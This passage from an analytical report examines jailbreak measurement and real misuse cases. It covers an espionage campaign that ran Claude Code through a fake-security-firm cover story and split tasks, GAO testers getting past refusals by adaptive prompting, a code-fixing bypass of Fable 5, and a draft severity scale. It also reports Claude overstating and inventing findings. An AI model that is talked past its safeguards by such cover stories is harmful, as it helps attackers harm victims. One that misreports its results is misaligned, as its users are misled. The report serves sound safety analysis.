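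The results also depend on whether safeguards were running. Timm and colleagues used the developers' ordinary APIs, so their results reflect any filters the companies apply there. OpenAI's multi-turn test removes such filters to measure the model alone. Conley and Chang also used models through APIs, but without the system prompts and filters that a business might add to its own product. A bank's chatbot could therefore do better than the bare model in their table, or worse if its system prompt gave attackers something to exploit.

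The choice of judges can change a result as much as the choice of attack. In Franco's PAIR test of Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the first automatic scorer had counted as successes, which lowered the success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. The required level of agreement also matters, as the combined results for tree search and persuasion show.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
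|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least four of five | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the most lenient rule but much better under the strictest. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the answers it judged, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%, so when all five must agree, the result depends mostly on Gemini.

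A judge also has to read the whole answer. Franco examined a sample of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive prompts and found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal or a warning, then supplied the harmful material. A scorer that checked only the opening words would have counted them as safe.

Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes. If it missed that share for every technique, a combination would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach a measured rate of 75% (0.75 ÷ 0.764). Hundreds of combinations passed on Grok 4.5, so the misses can't be spread that evenly, but the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably still too low. The test may therefore have missed a technique that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6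 Sol.

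## What successful attacks gave their users, November 2025 to November 2026

A success rate measures how often an attack produces harmful answers, but not how much those answers help the user. A jailbroken model might explain something its user could not have worked out alone, or it might repeat information that is easy to find with a web search. People who study misuse use the term "uplift" for what someone can do with the model's help beyond what they could do without it. Uplift is hard to estimate for real attackers because nobody can observe what they would have done without the model.

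### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and spent ten days investigating it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude can run commands as well as write text.

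Claude's training should lead it to refuse to break into strangers' networks, so the operators needed a jailbreak, part of which was role-play. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. In its shorter announcement of the same title, Anthropic wrote instead that the operators had told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm, and they may have done both.

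The operators' software also broke each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and only the software tracked the whole attack and combined results across sessions. This closely resembles what Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call session splitting, which they could not test because they found no suitable implementation. The operators had apparently built one a year before that review.

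The cover story was a good choice because real security testers ask for much the same work as intruders. But Anthropic detected the campaign because it went on for so long, then banned the accounts and notified the victims. By then the group had stolen data from some of them.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data it found. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

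Those examples leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software framework, which was the hardest part of the operation. They also had to connect Claude to other tools and check its results before it moved on to the next stage. The 80% to 90% figure therefore describes running an attack with a system that a skilled team had already built.

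Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate of labour is the closest thing to a measure of uplift in this case, but one cannot calculate how much labour the group saved without knowing how many people it employed. Still, being able to run several intrusions at once clearly makes an operator more dangerous, even if each intrusion is ordinary.

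The group relied heavily on open-source tools that security testers already use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code to connect them. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might soon run attacks on this scale. This case doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the attackers were well funded and had to build a complicated framework first, although someone else could copy or buy such a framework.

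Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. In its announcement, Anthropic originally said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, but the next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### What outsiders questioned

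Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that help other organizations recognize the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders could not tell whether the group had attacked them too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared this information privately with technology companies and other partners. The public therefore has no independent way to check Anthropic's account.

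Beaumont also thought the techniques were standard and that existing defences could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done just as well with ordinary tools. Anthropic's report does not separate the two, so Klein's estimate of ten people may include work that conventional software would have automated anyway.

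Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the group used Claude, because Chinese state hackers have private models and an American AI company was likely to notice the group's activity. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, but the availability of private models affects any estimate of uplift. If the group could have used a private model that never refused, the jailbreak gave it only the difference in ability between that model and Claude. The ten-person estimate instead compares Claude with having no AI.

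### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators played the part of criminals and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. Experts helped them choose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test per platform. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies the platforms only by letter, so the results don't show which company did worst.

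All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing material or suspending an account, but the investigators always got past them with what GAO describes as common techniques, which it does not name. GAO had listed role-play and gradual escalation among the known ways to bypass safeguards in an earlier paper, but this does not show that its investigators used either.

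In a letter, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). This is one hint that the testers used some kind of cover story. But Anthropic also told GAO that it could not verify the findings, so it may have been making a general point.

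*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the tests by Brinsa (2026), describes more of the procedure. The investigators opened individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free plans and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They first tried prompts written in advance, using material from NIST, the non-profit research organization MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new message on the last answer, and succeeded. Franco's tests and aiXamine found the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks.

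Four successes in four tests is a small sample. An approach with a 47% success rate would still succeed in all four tests about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The testers were also pretending to be novices. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a real novice might take longer than 12 hours or give up after the first refusals.

OpenAI's response to GAO reached a different result from the same conversations by counting individual answers. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. By GAO's standard, the conversations were a complete success for the attacker. Both assessments can be right if the three bad answers contained what mattered most, or if many acceptable answers added up to something dangerous. OpenAI was also reviewing its own product, and a stricter reviewer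 might have found more than three bad answers.

Brinsa recounts that one company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. A suspension may stop a user from getting more help, but the user keeps whatever the model has already written.

### Old information, assembled quickly

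GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but was concerned that the platforms combined it into a workable plan within hours, when the same task might otherwise take weeks or months. By this account, a bypass mainly saves its user time, and perhaps reduces the expertise they need.

The evidence that the plans were workable is fairly good. GAO investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and checked whether they could buy suggested materials. They built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, did not verify every step. They considered a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, but did not predict that the attack would succeed. They also found errors, including misplaced roads on a map.

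GAO's estimate of the time saved is less well supported, because nobody in the four tests did the same work without AI. A proper experiment would randomly give some people a chatbot and others only a search engine, set them all the same task, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. A third group could use a chatbot that kept refusing harmful requests. Plans draw partly on harmless facts that a chatbot will give anybody, so comparing this group with the first would measure the effect of the bypass itself. The bypass clearly mattered in at least one of GAO's tests, where the platform withheld the device's technical details until the investigators got round its safeguards.

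Even so, the claim that AI saves time is plausible. People use chatbots in ordinary jobs for tasks like gathering scattered facts and fitting them to a particular place and date, and there is little reason to think chatbots would be slower for a criminal.

All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, and Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. GAO's results do not measure the effect of those improvements. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January 2027, when she takes over the Senate's Homeland Security Committee.

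Real attackers have had mixed results. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), authorities believe that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, while Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases are evidence that people seek such help, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a model may never refuse a user who describes an innocent purpose.

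### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody. It did the same with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to a small number of trusted partners. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

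Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later learned that officials had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

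Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. A government official who knew the safeguards had a flaw, but not how serious it was, might reasonably have wanted the model offline until someone found out.

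The bypass has not been shown to involve role-play or multi-turn priming. In Anthropic's first description, based on what officials had told it, the user essentially asked the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. That request involves no character, story or preparatory messages. It relies on an ambiguity in the task, because fixing a flaw requires finding it first.

Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same. After reviewing Amazon's report, it tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave its user nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

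This answers whether the reported output was dangerous, but only partly answers what the bypass could unlock, because weak and strong models will both find an easy flaw. Finding out would require testing the bypass on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The company also had an interest in getting its product back. It reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

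Anthropic responded by training a classifier that almost always stops the reported technique but interrupts ordinary programming more often. Its practical benefit is hard to judge. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. A user may therefore still find them unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request. The classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on flaws that are harder to find.

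Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, stop nearly all new releases. The argument has some force, because the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it had begun to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. But its argument shows only that not every jailbreak justifies taking a model offline. Some still may, and in June 2026 the industry and the government had no agreed way of identifying them.

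### Claims by independent jailbreakers

Schneier (2026) also reported a bypass that June. The very short post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, states that people had already got round the restrictions meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Commenters attributed this to someone known as Pliny the Liberator, and one linked to an announcement on X.

This claim remains unproven. A social media post may show that a model once produced something it should have refused, but judging how serious that was would also require the number of attempts, an expert's opinion of the answer, and tests of the same technique on other requests. One commenter accepted that Pliny had broken into nearly every model but doubted that it meant much, because hardly anyone else has the skill or experience to do it. That argument underestimates the risk if the technique spreads, as DAN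 did.

Anthropic's statements from the same weeks are also inconclusive. On 12 June the company maintained that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor, but that covers only the ones it knew about. Some of what independent jailbreakers celebrate would not count as a safety failure by Anthropic's standards. For example, the same commenter credited Pliny with extracting system prompts, which Anthropic publishes itself.

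Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. This lets independent jailbreakers have their claims checked, although Anthropic does the checking.

### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. They also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The draft scale covers only cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

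| Criterion | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

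The first criterion, capability gain, depends on whether the output would help an experienced hacker, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore take great skill to use and still produce only beginner-level material.

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. With an illustrative factor of five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, however easy or well known it is.

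Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable. Other reasons to raise it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to discover the flaw that month, and no other tool could have done so, the jailbreak would have counted as serious on the scale. If the same jailbreak leads a model to the flaw today, the level is 0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

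By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain and end up at level 0. The espionage campaign is harder to score. Its techniques were ordinary, which suggests a low score, but the scale also counts speeding up experts, and Klein thought Claude had done the work of several. However, the attackers had to build a framework first and check Claude's results, which would lower the scores for ease of weaponization and capability gain. GAO's tests fall outside the scale because they were not about cyberattacks, but they raise the same difficulty, since the platforms saved time without providing new information.

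A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because closing one route to information achieves little if ten others remain open. It works less well as a measure of overall danger. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a competitor's model becomes less severe on this scale, even though the public is no safer. Each company could then point to the others' models as a reason not to hurry. Anthropic also had a stake in the definition. It had just lost access to its own product for more than two weeks because of a bypass that the scale would probably rate at zero. It describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism.

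### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

The scale gives a lower score for capability gain if only some of the answers are good and only an expert can tell which. The attacker then still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. A jailbreak could itself cause this problem if the trick that gets past the safeguards also makes the model's answers less reliable.

Some attacks on Claude Opus 4 made it much worse at science questions, while the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks and OpenAI's best automated jailbreak lowered performance very little. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. Having to reassemble a scattered request or write in disguised language gives the model extra work while it answers, which a believable cover story in plain English does not.

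Fiction can also reduce the quality of answers by encouraging the model to merely sound right, as some DAN prompts did by demanding invented answers. The characters that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved mostly turned GPT-4o's refusals into harmless answers, so a user would have gained little from them.

The espionage group used a plain-language cover story, which by this reasoning should have reduced Claude's performance only slightly. Claude's fabrications don't prove a larger loss, because language models also invent things for users with honest purposes. CyberScoop calls the fabrications a flaw common to all AI-generated research. Blaming the jailbreak would require knowing how often Claude makes the same mistakes in an authorized security test, and Anthropic's report doesn't include that figure.

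How much a mistake matters also depends on how easily the user can check the answer. If a model claims to have found 100 passwords and only 40 work, the attacker can use software to try them all and soon have the 40 that work. But if a novice gets a ten-step plan for a physical attack, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole plan has about a 60% chance of being right (0.95¹⁰). The novice cannot tell which steps to doubt. GAO asked a bomb squad commander, but somebody planning a real attack could not safely do that.
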